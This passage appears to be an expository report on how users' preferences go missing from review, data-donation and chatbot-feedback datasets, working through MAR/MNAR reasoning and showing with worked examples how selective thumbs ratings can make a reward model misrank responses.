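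Larger datasets show the same tendency. For *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl analysed over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Yelp and Expedia. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer is a professor, they found that people with favourable opinions were much more likely to submit a review than people with negative or moderate ones. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) describes an experiment by Schoenmueller and her colleagues. Participants who had to review the last product they had used wrote less extreme reviews than those who could pick any past experience.

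Brandes and colleagues propose that people with mild opinions may stay silent because they forget or lose interest sooner, whereas most researchers have assumed that they get less out of posting. Suppose that each day, every guest who still has a review in mind has a 1% chance of writing it. If guests with strong opinions drop the idea at a rate of 5% a day and guests with mild opinions at 20% a day, about 17% of the first group will eventually write a review, compared with 5% of the second. A large imbalance can therefore build up even if guests who still have a review in mind are equally willing to write it on any given day, whether their opinions are strong or mild.

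The explanations lead to different predictions about reminders. If guests with mild opinions have forgotten to post, a reminder should prompt mostly those guests and make the reviews less extreme. If they never cared to post, or if most stays were in fact wonderful or awful, Brandes and colleagues' model predicts more extreme reviews after a reminder, at least when daily posting rates are as low as they were here.

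They tested this in 2017 with a large European travel site, which randomly varied whether customers got their first reminder one, two, five or nine days after a trip. The data covered 189,842 bookings, of which 18.6% led to a review. On the first day after travel, 55% of the reviews from customers who had received the email were extreme, compared with 61% from customers who had not. The later comparisons gave similar results. (The researchers counted scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 out of 6 as extreme, which is generous, but other definitions did not change the conclusion.)

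Forgetting therefore seems to explain some of the excess of extreme reviews, but not necessarily all of it. Brandes and colleagues also describe an experiment on Airbnb, where adding a $25 coupon to a reminder reduced extreme reviews further than the reminder alone, as one would expect if some guests with mild opinions remember but need a reason to write. Under either explanation the chance of a review depends on the opinion, so the distinction matters little for the statistics, but it does matter to a company deciding whether to spend its money on emails or coupons. The travel experiment shows that the email moved reviews towards the middle, but not how far they still were from what guests thought, because more than 80% of bookings never led to a review.

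### Frequent users supply most of the records

In online communities, a few people usually write most of the comments. Lisa Oswald and her team studied this by randomly assigning 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities and asking them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* describes how participants also completed weekly surveys, so the researchers heard from people who never posted, whom they would have missed by collecting only Reddit comments. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development warns in *Inequalities in online discourse* that when a small group dominates, extreme opinions can seem more widespread than they are. Participation may also reinforce itself. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* reports that people whose comments received more upvotes than downvotes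 tended to take part more later.

When a few people write most of the records, an average over records mostly reflects those people. Suppose a service has 10 frequent users who each leave 50 ratings, 80% of them positive, and 90 occasional users who each leave one rating, half of them positive. Of the 590 ratings in the log, 75% are positive. Averaging within each user first, and then across users, gives 53%. A company that wants to know about its typical user should report the second figure, which it can calculate from the log as long as each rating has a user identifier.

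An imbalance in activity is missing at random (MAR) if the log shows who left each record and if, among equally active people, opinion has no further effect on what they record. The second condition is harder to meet. An occasional user may well rate only the one answer in fifty that delighted or enraged them, and giving that user as much total weight as a frequent user then amplifies an unrepresentative record.

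The work on review polarity suggests that this is a real danger. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl found that people who review many products are less selective about which ones they review, so their reviews better represent customers' preferences. Columbia Business School reports that they advise platforms to give frequent reviewers more weight in the average, whereas the calculation above implies giving them less. Both can be right because they address different errors. Frequent reviewers give a fuller picture of their own opinions, but they may not share the opinions of everyone else. An analyst who has only the log has to guess which problem is worse.

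The imbalance can also vary by topic. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, distinguish two gaps. *Selection bias* is the difference between the general population and the people on a platform. *Participation bias* is the difference between the people on the platform and those who discuss a particular topic. For example, someone may post daily about football but never about abortion. In Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media*, Vosoughi suggests that people stick to topics that interest them or that they feel comfortable discussing in public.

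To measure participation bias without identifying anyone, the researchers combined posts with representative surveys. In one American poll, the share of people who thought it more important to control gun violence than to protect gun rights was 86% among Democratic men, 92% among Democratic women, 20% among Republican men and 26% among Republican women. If the people who post about guns answer like their group in the poll, the share of them in favour of control is a weighted average:

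share in favour = 0.86·w₁ + 0.92·w₂ + 0.20·w₃ + 0.26·w₄

The weights w are the unknown shares of the four groups among the people posting. Each additional survey question on the topic gives another equation, and a statistical model finds the weights that best fit all the equations, allowing for errors in inferring opinions from posts. Surveys by the Pew Research Center had found that Twitter's users leaned Democratic and were about evenly split between men and women. Among people posting about gun control, however, the model estimated slightly more Republicans than Democrats, and more men than women.

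The method assumes that, within each group, people who post hold the same opinions as people who don't, so that opinions are MAR given party and gender. Suppose, in a simplified version with only two groups, that 89% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans favour gun control, as do half of the people posting. The estimated share of Democrats among those posting would then be 41%. But the true share could be 50% if the Republicans who post are more committed to gun rights than other Republicans, and only 11% of them favour control. Reviews suggest that people with strong opinions do post more, so some of the estimated surplus of Republicans may really be a surplus of people with strong opinions. In either case, the people discussing gun control still differ from Twitter's users in general, but it is less certain that weighting by party and gender would be enough to correct for the difference.

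### Some people never appear

European law entitles people to a copy of the data that a platform holds about them. In *data donation* studies, researchers survey a group of users, then ask them to download their data and share it. Because the survey comes first, researchers can compare the users who shared their data with those who didn't, which gives a rare view of people who leave no record.

Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, asked 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel in Germany to donate data. Among the students, 63% said they were willing, but only 20% donated. In the panel, 52% said they were willing and 12% donated. The donors leaned further to the left and had better technical skills than the survey respondents as a whole. In the panel, the share of frequent users of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube was also 8 to 11 percentage points higher among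 donors than among all respondents.

The researchers found no consistent difference in age, gender, education or income. Survey organisations most often weight by these variables, so a donated dataset could match the population on all of them and still overstate how much people use social media. Weighting by the use reported in the survey would help.

In a study of how people engage with news on social media, some students told interviewers that they wouldn't donate their data because they never used the platforms for news and thought their data unimportant. Hase and Haim call this evidence anecdotal, but it is a clear example of missing-not-at-random data, because the students' data were missing due to the behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

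Standard data donation procedures let people inspect their data and delete entries before sharing it. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) examined who used this option and what they removed. Of 2,318 German users of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, 297 donated data in the first round, and 40 of those donors deleted something.

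Few people deleted anything. Those who deleted Facebook data removed on average about 80% of the entries in the categories they touched, such as lists of friends. For YouTube, the average was about a quarter in the first round and less in the second. People seem to have removed what they could read and recognise as personal. They tended to delete comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed, and nobody deleted their TikTok viewing history, which consists of times and links and reveals little at a glance.

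Whether the deletions make the data MNAR depends on how people chose what to delete. If someone removes a few searches because they concern a medical condition, no other column in the dataset is likely to account for the gap. But people who wipe their whole search history on principle may have searched for the same things as people of the same age and gender who kept theirs. The high proportions that people deleted from Facebook and Instagram fit wholesale deletion better, but Wedel and Ohme could only count the deletions in each category, not read the deleted entries. Donors who deleted data were about six years younger on average than those who didn't, and did not differ significantly in gender, education or political leaning. If age were the whole explanation, the deletions would be MAR given age.

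For most purposes, refusals to donate data matter more than deletions. About 87% of the people Wedel and Ohme surveyed donated nothing in the first round. Refusal and deletion may also be connected. Among people who donated in the first round but not the second, 18% had deleted some data, whereas only three people deleted data in both rounds. People may have come to trust the researchers, or the less trusting ones may have dropped out. If they dropped out, the later data look more complete because the people who most wanted to withhold data have left.

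Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent from a dataset, even if the data are missing at random (MAR). An analyst who knows that a dataset has too few older users can give more weight to the ones it contains. If it contains none, the analyst has to assume that older people resemble some younger group, and more records from that younger group cannot test the assumption.

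## Where users' preferences drop out of feedback datasets

People's opinions of a chatbot can be lost from a feedback dataset long before anyone decides whether to rate a response. Some people never start using the chatbot or soon abandon it, and others seldom use it. Some users do not let the company train on their conversations, most of the rest give no feedback, and developers discard some of the feedback they receive.

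### The chance of being recorded

Take someone in the *target population*, the people whose preferences the dataset should describe, and an occasion on which they could have asked the chatbot something. Let Y be 1 if the answer would satisfy them and 0 if it would not. Their judgement reaches the dataset (R = 1) only if they have the product (A), use it on that occasion (U), permit training on the conversation (C) and give feedback (F), and the developer keeps that feedback (K). By the chain rule of probability,

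P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(A | Y, X) · P(U | A, Y, X) · P(C | A, U, Y, X) · P(F | A, U, C, Y, X) · P(K | A, U, C, F, Y, X)

Each factor is the probability that a person who has passed the earlier stages also passes the next one. The data are missing at random (MAR) if no factor depends on Y given the logged information X. If any factor does, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), unless the other factors exactly cancel its effect.

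Suppose the chatbot's answers would satisfy half of the target population, and the two halves pass the stages at these invented rates:

| Stage | Would be satisfied | Would be dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Has the product | 90% | 60% |
| Uses it on this occasion | 50% | 40% |
| Permits training | 80% | 80% |
| Gives feedback | 1% | 2% |
| Developer keeps the feedback | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 0.18% | 0.19% |

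About 48% of the recorded judgements are positive, which is close to the true figure of 50% for the target population but far too low for current users. Current users are satisfied with 65% of the answers they get, because many people who would be dissatisfied have left or stay away. If the company got satisfied and dissatisfied users to give feedback equally often, its figure would rise to 65%, which is correct for current users but further from the truth for the target population.

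### Taking up the product and using it often

Studies at two companies provide evidence that dissatisfied users leave. Han and colleagues examined which users of Meta's AI assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A thumbs-down ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active, and an equal rise in the ratio of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers and inferred users' sentiment from the wording of their prompts. Users whose prompts were more negative over four weeks were somewhat less likely to return in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

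Both links are modest, and neither study shows that dissatisfaction made people leave. But if the people who leave are less satisfied on average, for whatever reason, feedback from the remaining users will overstate the average satisfaction of everyone who tried the product. Later judgements could still be MAR if departures depended only on reactions the company had already logged, but the company has no logged reaction to adjust for when someone quits without clicking anything.

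People who never tried the product leave even less data. Another company's users are a doubtful substitute for them, because different models attract different groups of people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

Researchers sometimes filter out light users. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests to an assistant in nine weeks, to avoid newcomers who were just typing greetings. They based this threshold on the median, so it excluded roughly half of the assistant's more than 10,000 users, presumably including some who had tried it and given up.

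Among those who remain, both usage and the number of judgements per person vary widely. On a public site where visitors compare 3D objects made by AI, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes by May 2025. *3D Arena* (2025) describes this as broad participation, because the median user cast 8 votes and only 3.7% cast more than 50. Those 300 or so people must still have cast at least 12% of all votes, and could have cast almost two thirds, given the published figures. As with ratings and reviews, this imbalance is MAR only if, among equally active people, opinion has no further effect on what they record.

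### Permission to train on conversations

Nearly all leading chatbot developers train on users' conversations by default, according to a Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI finding cited in University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). The roundup also reports that Anthropic adopted this arrangement in August 2025 and extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who do not opt out. Data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

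Anthropic's earlier policy was much more selective. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported at the time that the company did not train on users' requests by default, but treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as explicit permission to use that response. Users who gave no feedback therefore contributed no data unless their conversations were flagged for safety review.

OpenAI still has a version of this rule. Under its policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks a thumb, even if they have opted out. Opting out therefore removes only the conversations that the user didn't rate. Every usable conversation from these users has a rating, so an analyst who used only those conversations would calculate a response rate of 100% for them.

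Opting out removes every signal that a user gives without intending it as feedback, such as copying an answer. Whether this creates bias depends on who opts out and why. If opting out depends only on whether people noticed the setting, and noticing it is unrelated to their preferences, the loss is *missing completely at random* (MCAR). If older users opt out more often, but people of the same age have similar preferences whether or not they opt out, the loss is MAR given age. If people who distrust AI companies both opt out more and think less of the answers, the loss is MNAR, because a usage log does not record distrust. ChatGPT users can also switch to a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use for training. If someone does this only for medical questions, their record looks complete but contains no medical questions.

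Business users are a simpler case. OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business plans or API unless the customer opts in. The chance that a conversation enters the dataset depends on the type of account, which OpenAI knows, so the missing data count as MAR. But weighting cannot fill the gap if no business customers opt in. If a lawyer drafts contracts on the account of a firm that hasn't opted in and looks up recipes on a personal one, only the recipe conversations can be used for training.

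### How often users give feedback

Users rarely press the feedback buttons in a product. Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset that includes comments users make in the conversation itself, such as "wrong", and even these appeared in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The rate is far higher on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors come to compare two anonymous models. Figures in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) work out to about one reaction for every three turns on the site.

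| Setting | Type of feedback | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | Love reaction | about 0.1% of messages |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| ChatGPT | Comments in the conversation | 3.9% of conversations |
| compar:IA | Any reaction | about 32% of turns |

Some of these differences come from how much effort the feedback takes. To leave a Love reaction, Meta's users have to press and hold the message, then choose the heart. Nam and colleagues say the rate at Google is low mainly because developers lack the motivation to interrupt their work.

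The feedback also comes disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation. Han and colleagues observed that Love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which people bond with the assistant, and that users often use them to end a conversation warmly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, saw similar habits among people chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, and they often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question but reacted once it gave a concrete answer. The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Neither group published rates by topic, so the size of these differences is unknown.

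Feedback can be concentrated in some topics and still be MAR, because the topic can be read from the conversation. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts by assuming that the missingness mechanism is ignorable among conversations on the same topic. This assumption would fail if, among people writing a wedding speech, those who loved the draft were more likely to press the heart button, as the button's purpose suggests they would be.

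When users react at the end of a conversation, their opinion is recorded but can be attached to the wrong message. A user who is grateful for a whole conversation reacts to its last message, which may be just a goodbye, and the useful question that the chatbot asked five messages earlier gets no reaction.

Every example in Meta's training data has a label, so missing preferences are not visible. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label of 1 if the response had received a Love reaction or 0 if it had not. They oversampled the loved responses until these made up 10% of the data. A label of 0 could mean that the user hated the response, liked it but did not react, or did not know about the Love reaction. Wang and colleagues warn against labelling all of these cases 0.

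### Why people stay silent

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot disappoints them. Eleven used chatbots for demanding work at technology companies or universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly asked everyday questions. The researchers were interested in any kind of feedback, including corrections typed into the chat.

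Participants often began by repeating or rephrasing the request, which one put down to "sheer laziness". Others started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot or finished the task themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer. The five less experienced users, who did not realise that they could give feedback, were especially likely to give up.

These reasons have different statistical consequences. Whether people know about the buttons depends on their experience, which a company could approximate from account age, but whether they give up depends on the quality of the answers. One participant stopped giving feedback once the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned tasks that still weren't working after 15 to 20 minutes. For such people, the worst conversations yield the least feedback, which makes the data MNAR. The sixteen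 interviews are evidence that some people behave this way, but they can't establish how common it is.

The interviews also cast doubt on whether copying an answer means the user approves of it. One participant admitted to copying answers without checking them when short of time, and another accepted mediocre answers and fixed them by hand. A company that counted every copied answer as a success would record both as satisfied.

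Some feedback is missing because of how the product is designed. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In others, the feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over the answer or pressed and held it. A few products accepted feedback on their website but not in their phone app. These differences depend on the product and the device, which the company knows, so on their own they are unlikely to make the data MNAR.

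Frik and colleagues also asked 13 eBay customers to imagine a problem with an AI feature and show how they would report it. They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For more serious problems, such as harmful answers, some passed over the thumbs and looked for a report link or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. Product reviews overrepresent extreme opinions, but thumbs data may lack some of the most serious complaints because users send them elsewhere. Because participants were asked to report the problem, the test cannot show how many people would have done so unprompted. Several doubted that anyone at the company would read what they wrote.

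### Whether satisfied or dissatisfied users respond more

The direction of the bias is unclear. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* assumes, rather than measures, that dissatisfied users respond more (P(R = 1 | Y = 0) > P(R = 1 | Y = 1)). The assumption is plausible, but the interviews suggest that people who give up in frustration respond less, and the radio listeners in the study by Marlin and colleagues said they were most likely to rate songs they loved.

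The form of the feedback probably matters more than any general tendency to praise or complain. Nam and colleagues classified about 7% of developers' turns as negative and only 1% as positive. They suggest that people often have to point out a fault to get a better answer, but gain nothing from giving praise. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, companies almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. With Meta's heart, users can express only approval. The same users could therefore appear deeply unhappy in a dataset of typed complaints and delighted in a dataset of hearts.

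The mix of people who respond can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied whether conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions were becoming more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They caution that these users chose to give a rating, and that the data differ from general traffic and may over-represent problematic interactions.

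The share of worrying conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Improved models may have given people less reason to complain about basic failures. If 80 of every 100 ratings once concerned such failures and 20 concerned personal problems, halving the first group would raise the share of personal problems from 20% to 33%, even if nobody's personal conversations had changed. The researchers also found the increase within individual high-risk topics, so a shift between topics cannot fully explain it. The people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Nobody can check whether the bias in the ratings stayed constant, so the trend may not hold for conversations in general.

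### How the channels differ

Thumbs buttons leave almost every choice to the user. Other ways of collecting preferences take some of those choices away:

| Channel | Who decides what gets judged | How a judgement goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotation | The developer assigns it | The person is not in the annotator pool |
| Comparisons inside a product | The developer decides when to show two answers | The user ignores the request |
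| Thumbs and reactions | The user | The user does not click |
| Implicit signals | The developer defines which behaviour counts | The behaviour does not reveal the opinion |
| Public voting sites | Visitors write the prompts and the site usually picks the models | People do not visit, or leave without voting |

Paid annotation largely solves the problem of users not giving feedback. Nie and colleagues gave some annotators finished conversations from real users and had others chat with the AI characters. The annotators compared alternative responses, answered set questions about quality and rewrote poor replies. The company preferred their judgements to users' reactions as its main training signal because it could control the data's quality and composition more closely.

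People still have to enter the annotator pool, and those who accept such work may differ from everyone else. The real conversations they judge also come only from people who passed the earlier stages of adoption, use and permission. In addition, the annotator's opinion replaces the user's. Han and colleagues object that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about, and *Users as Annotators* argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. An annotator can confirm that advice on repotting an orchid is correct without sharing the impatience of the person who asked for it. The resulting dataset may have no gaps, but it measures something slightly different from users' own preferences. Some researchers recruit annotators to represent a population, which addresses only the problem of who enters the annotator pool.

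**Comparisons inside a product** ask users themselves to judge answers. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. If the company chooses these occasions at random, the preferences it doesn't ask for are missing completely at random (MCAR), and it knows exactly how many people it asked. But answering is voluntary, and users who see little difference between the answers have little reason to choose, so the completed comparisons may contain too many clear preferences.

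**Implicit signals** can provide a value for every response. Among other signals, Nie and colleagues tested whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, which they took as a sign of an engaging reply. That may be reasonable for a chat with a fictional character, but a developer who keeps typing may well be trying to get a broken answer fixed. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns on average, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

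Nam and colleagues score each answer by the sentiment of the user's next prompt, so the last answer in a conversation never gets a score. These last answers make up about one in six of all answers, and they include those that finally solved the user's problem and those that made the user give up. Thumbs ratings seem to accumulate at the end of conversations, at least in Meta's social chatbots, so the two signals could complement each other.

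**Public voting sites** attract people who want to compare models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote. This prevents visitors from voting based on a model's reputation or judging only the models they already like, but it doesn't affect who visits.

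The languages of the prompts give some indication of who votes. In a release of about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025, the four most frequent were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Spanish and Hindi, which have many times more speakers than Polish, are not among them. An analyst can weight the votes by language, since it is visible in the prompt, but a visitor's reasons for coming are harder to observe.

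The French site has a similar problem. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that its volunteers tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, partly because the organisers recruit through schools and professional networks. It adds that visitors may write short, simple prompts to test the models and may ask more questions about French culture than they would in daily life. Even with a high response rate, such a site therefore provides little evidence about the preferences of people who use a chatbot to get something done.

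### What developers filter out

Developers remove some of the judgements they collect, and a few of their rules for doing so depend only on information they keep. For example, Nie and colleagues pruned near-duplicate prompts, limited any one AI character to 3% of the conversations and ensured that at least 10% of the samples were first turns. Rules like these change the mix of conversations, but the removed judgements are missing at random (MAR) given the prompt, the character and the position in the conversation.

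Other rules exclude votes based on the judgement itself. *What Wins a Vote?* drops ties, following earlier work on such data, and keeps 137,293 decisive votes on French prompts. Ties are judgements too, and without them the data cover only the times people had a preference, which makes opinion look more divided than it was.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted comments from real conversations and kept only those that should apply to every future user asking the same question. A language model did this filtering and kept 47.9% of the comments. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the filter is meant to remove the second comment. They also left out positive feedback because they were studying how comments help a model improve a faulty answer. Both choices suit that purpose,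 but in a preference dataset meant to represent users, the same filter would remove many of the preferences on which users differ.

Filters for careless users can have this effect unintentionally. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing people answers from two models, A and B, where A wins a share μ of comparisons in the whole population. It assumes that user j chooses A with probability

P(user j chooses A) = 1/2 + η_j · (μ − 1/2)

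where η_j, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. If A wins 70% of the time overall, a fully attentive user should choose it 70% of the time and someone clicking at random should choose it 50% of the time. The developer estimates η_j from each user's choices and discards the users with low values.

But suppose a careful reader likes terse answers and prefers B 70% of the time. When μ is above one half, the formula cannot produce a probability below one half, so the best-fitting value of η_j is 0 and the filter treats this reader's choices as random. The derivation assumes that all users ask similar kinds of questions, and the paper suggests grouping users when they do not. Grouping would protect people who ask unusual questions, but it would protect people with unusual tastes only if the groups happened to separate them from other users.

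Reading time is a more neutral test of attention. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day voting event where the organisers counted only votes from people who had enough time to read both answers. They also discarded all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check and removed other noisy votes, which left 1,291 of the 1,685 votes. Some of the fast votes were surely careless. Others may have come from people who saw at a glance that one answer was useless, and if so, the filter removed strong preferences.

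Disagreement between annotators is another common reason to discard data. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses and trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed. On a test set of unanimous judgements, that model was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on one randomly chosen judgement for every pair, including the disputed ones. In that experiment, removing disputed pairs discarded minority opinions without making the model more accurate. The researchers caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement.

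In filtering, unlike in all the earlier stages, the developer has the data that goes missing. Anyone with the unfiltered data can compare the discarded judgements with the retained ones to see whether the filter removes some opinions more often than others.

### No direct measurement of silent users' opinions

Marlin and colleagues compared listeners' ratings of songs they chose to rate with ratings of songs drawn at random. No published study appears to have done the equivalent for chatbots by asking a random sample of users for the judgement that others volunteer. The conclusion that chatbot feedback is MNAR is therefore an inference from how people describe their behaviour, who stops using the products, and what happens with ratings and reviews elsewhere. The inference is strong, because it would be surprising if opinions had no effect on any of the five stages, but nobody has measured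 the size of that effect, or even its direction, in a typical product.

Nam and colleagues randomly sampled 372 users from those above a usage threshold. Their method detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. The sentiment and the rating tended to agree when a turn had both, but only 32 turns did.

These sentiment labels are still guesses, because nobody asked the users how they felt. When two of the researchers read a sample of the prompts, they agreed with the automatic label in 85% of the negative cases, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. Neutral turns made up about three quarters of the total. If a quarter of them expressed approval or annoyance, the method missed sentiment in almost 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as it flagged. A satisfied developer may also just type the next request,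 and nobody could tell from that prompt whether the developer was satisfied or indifferent.

Companies could ask a random sample of users for feedback, much as ChatGPT does when it shows two answers, and count how many don't respond. But some people would close the box without answering, and their opinions would be missing for much the same reasons as before.

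## What a reward model learns from selectively recorded preferences

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how any assumed difference between the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback would affect a reward model, even without measuring the opinions of silent users. Some modest differences would reverse the model's ranking of two responses, even though some large ones would do no harm.

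### The log-odds of recorded approval

Suppose a response satisfies a share q of the users who receive it. Let π₁ be the response propensity of the satisfied users and π₀ that of the dissatisfied ones. (These symbols are unrelated to π, which stood for the assistant earlier.) If everyone who clicks does so honestly, a share qπ₁ of all users click thumbs-up and a share (1 − q)π₀ click thumbs-down. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of approval among the recorded cases:

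recorded odds = q/(1 − q) · π₁/π₀

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

recorded log-odds = true log-odds + log(π₁/π₀)

A developer can train a reward model on such ratings by making it predict a thumbs-up with probability σ(r). The score r is then the log-odds of a thumbs-up, so with enough data the model learns the true score plus log(π₁/π₀).

The formula also gives the imbalance needed to explain a given gap. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* mentions a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but true quality was estimated at 83%. The odds are 0.52 and 4.9, so to explain the gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The 83% estimate comes from an earlier filing on the same method.

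If π₁/π₀ is the same for every response, the model adds the same constant to every score. This changes neither the ranking of responses nor the result of the training that follows. For example, adding 0.7 to every reward adds 0.7 to the training objective of every possible assistant, so the same assistant still scores highest.

Epidemiologists have long relied on this property in case-control studies of rare diseases, which recruit most of the people who have the disease and only a small fraction of those who don't. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that logistic regression on such a sample still estimates the effect of each risk factor correctly, provided recruitment depends only on whether a person has the disease. Only the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, is wrong, by exactly the log ratio of the two recruitment rates. The textbook also cites a 2001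 result by Kagan that only the logistic model has this property. The ranking of responses, however, holds whatever model the developer fits, because multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order.

In theory, the ratio can differ between prompts without causing a problem, because an assistant chooses among responses to the same prompt. It wouldn't matter if people who ask for wedding speeches were readier to click thumbs-up than people who ask about tax. In practice, a company rarely has ratings of several responses to one prompt, so its reward model has to generalise from similar prompts. If most wedding speeches are warm and most tax answers are dry, the model may score warmth too highly because people who ask for wedding speeches click thumbs-up more readily.

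### When the ranking reverses

The harm comes when the ratio differs between responses that compete with each other. Suppose an assistant could answer a prompt plainly or warmly. The plain answer satisfies more people, but those who like the warm one are more inclined to show it:

| | Plain answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who click | 0.5% | 2% |
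| Dissatisfied users who click | 1% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up per 100,000 users | 350 | 1,200 |
| Thumbs-down per 100,000 users | 300 | 400 |
| Recorded approval | 54% | 75% |
| True log-odds | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| log(π₁/π₀) | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Recorded log-odds | 0.15 | 1.10 |

A reward model trained on these clicks would score the warm answer almost a point higher, although the plain answer should score 0.44 higher. With more clicks, the model would produce this wrong ranking more consistently. Han and colleagues observed that Love reactions cluster in personal and affectionate conversations, which makes this kind of pattern plausible, though its real size is unknown.

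Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give the general rule in terms of odds ratios. The true odds of satisfaction are 2.33 for the plain answer and 1.5 for the warm one, a ratio of 1.56. The odds ratio in the recorded data equals the true one multiplied by

(π₁/π₀ for the plain answer) / (π₁/π₀ for the warm answer) = 0.5/2 = 0.25

which gives 0.39. Since this is below 1, the recorded data favour the warm answer. The reversal did not need a fourfold difference between the two ratios. Anything above 1.56 would have been enough, and the closer two responses are in quality, the smaller the difference that reverses them.

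A response that attracts more clicks causes no problem here if the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users rise in the same proportion. If both groups reacted twice as often to warm answers, for example, the doubling would cancel out of π₁/π₀. Adding the same number of percentage points to both rates, however, changes the ratio. Suppose that 1% of dissatisfied users click on a plain answer, and that being satisfied and receiving a warm answer each add one percentage point to this rate. The ratio π₁/π₀ is then 2%/1% = 2 for plain answers and 3%/2% = 1.5 for warm ones. If warm answers satisfy 60% of users and plain ones 55%, recorded approval will be 69% for warm answers and 71% for plain ones, so warm answers will look worse than plain ones even though they satisfy more users.

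Jiang and Ding prove that the bias always runs in this direction when both influences raise the chance that a preference is recorded and their effects add up. An analyst who knew that the users' habits met these conditions could tell which answer the data was biased towards without knowing any of the rates.

### Counting silence as disapproval

Some datasets contain only positive records, such as the records of copied answers that Wang and colleagues study. If a developer labels every uncopied answer as bad, the model learns to predict qπ₁, the share of all users who leave a positive record.

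For the plain and warm answers above, these shares are 0.35% and 1.2%, so the model would rate the warm answer more than three times as likely to please. When silence counts as disapproval, a correct ranking requires π₁ itself to be the same for all responses, whereas with two buttons only the ratio π₁/π₀ has to be the same. A general rise in people's readiness to react therefore raises the score, although it would cancel out if both buttons existed. A model trained this way on copies would learn to favor responses that people have reason to copy.

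The same thing happens if a company has both buttons but trains the reward model to distinguish thumbs-up from everything else, because this discards the thumbs-down clicks needed for the cancellation.

### Why pairwise choices are less exposed

The derivation also works for comparisons between two responses a and b, with "prefers a" in place of "is satisfied". Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true log-odds that a user prefers a are r(a) − r(b), so

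recorded log-odds = r(a) − r(b) + log[ P(R = 1 | prefers a) / P(R = 1 | prefers b) ]

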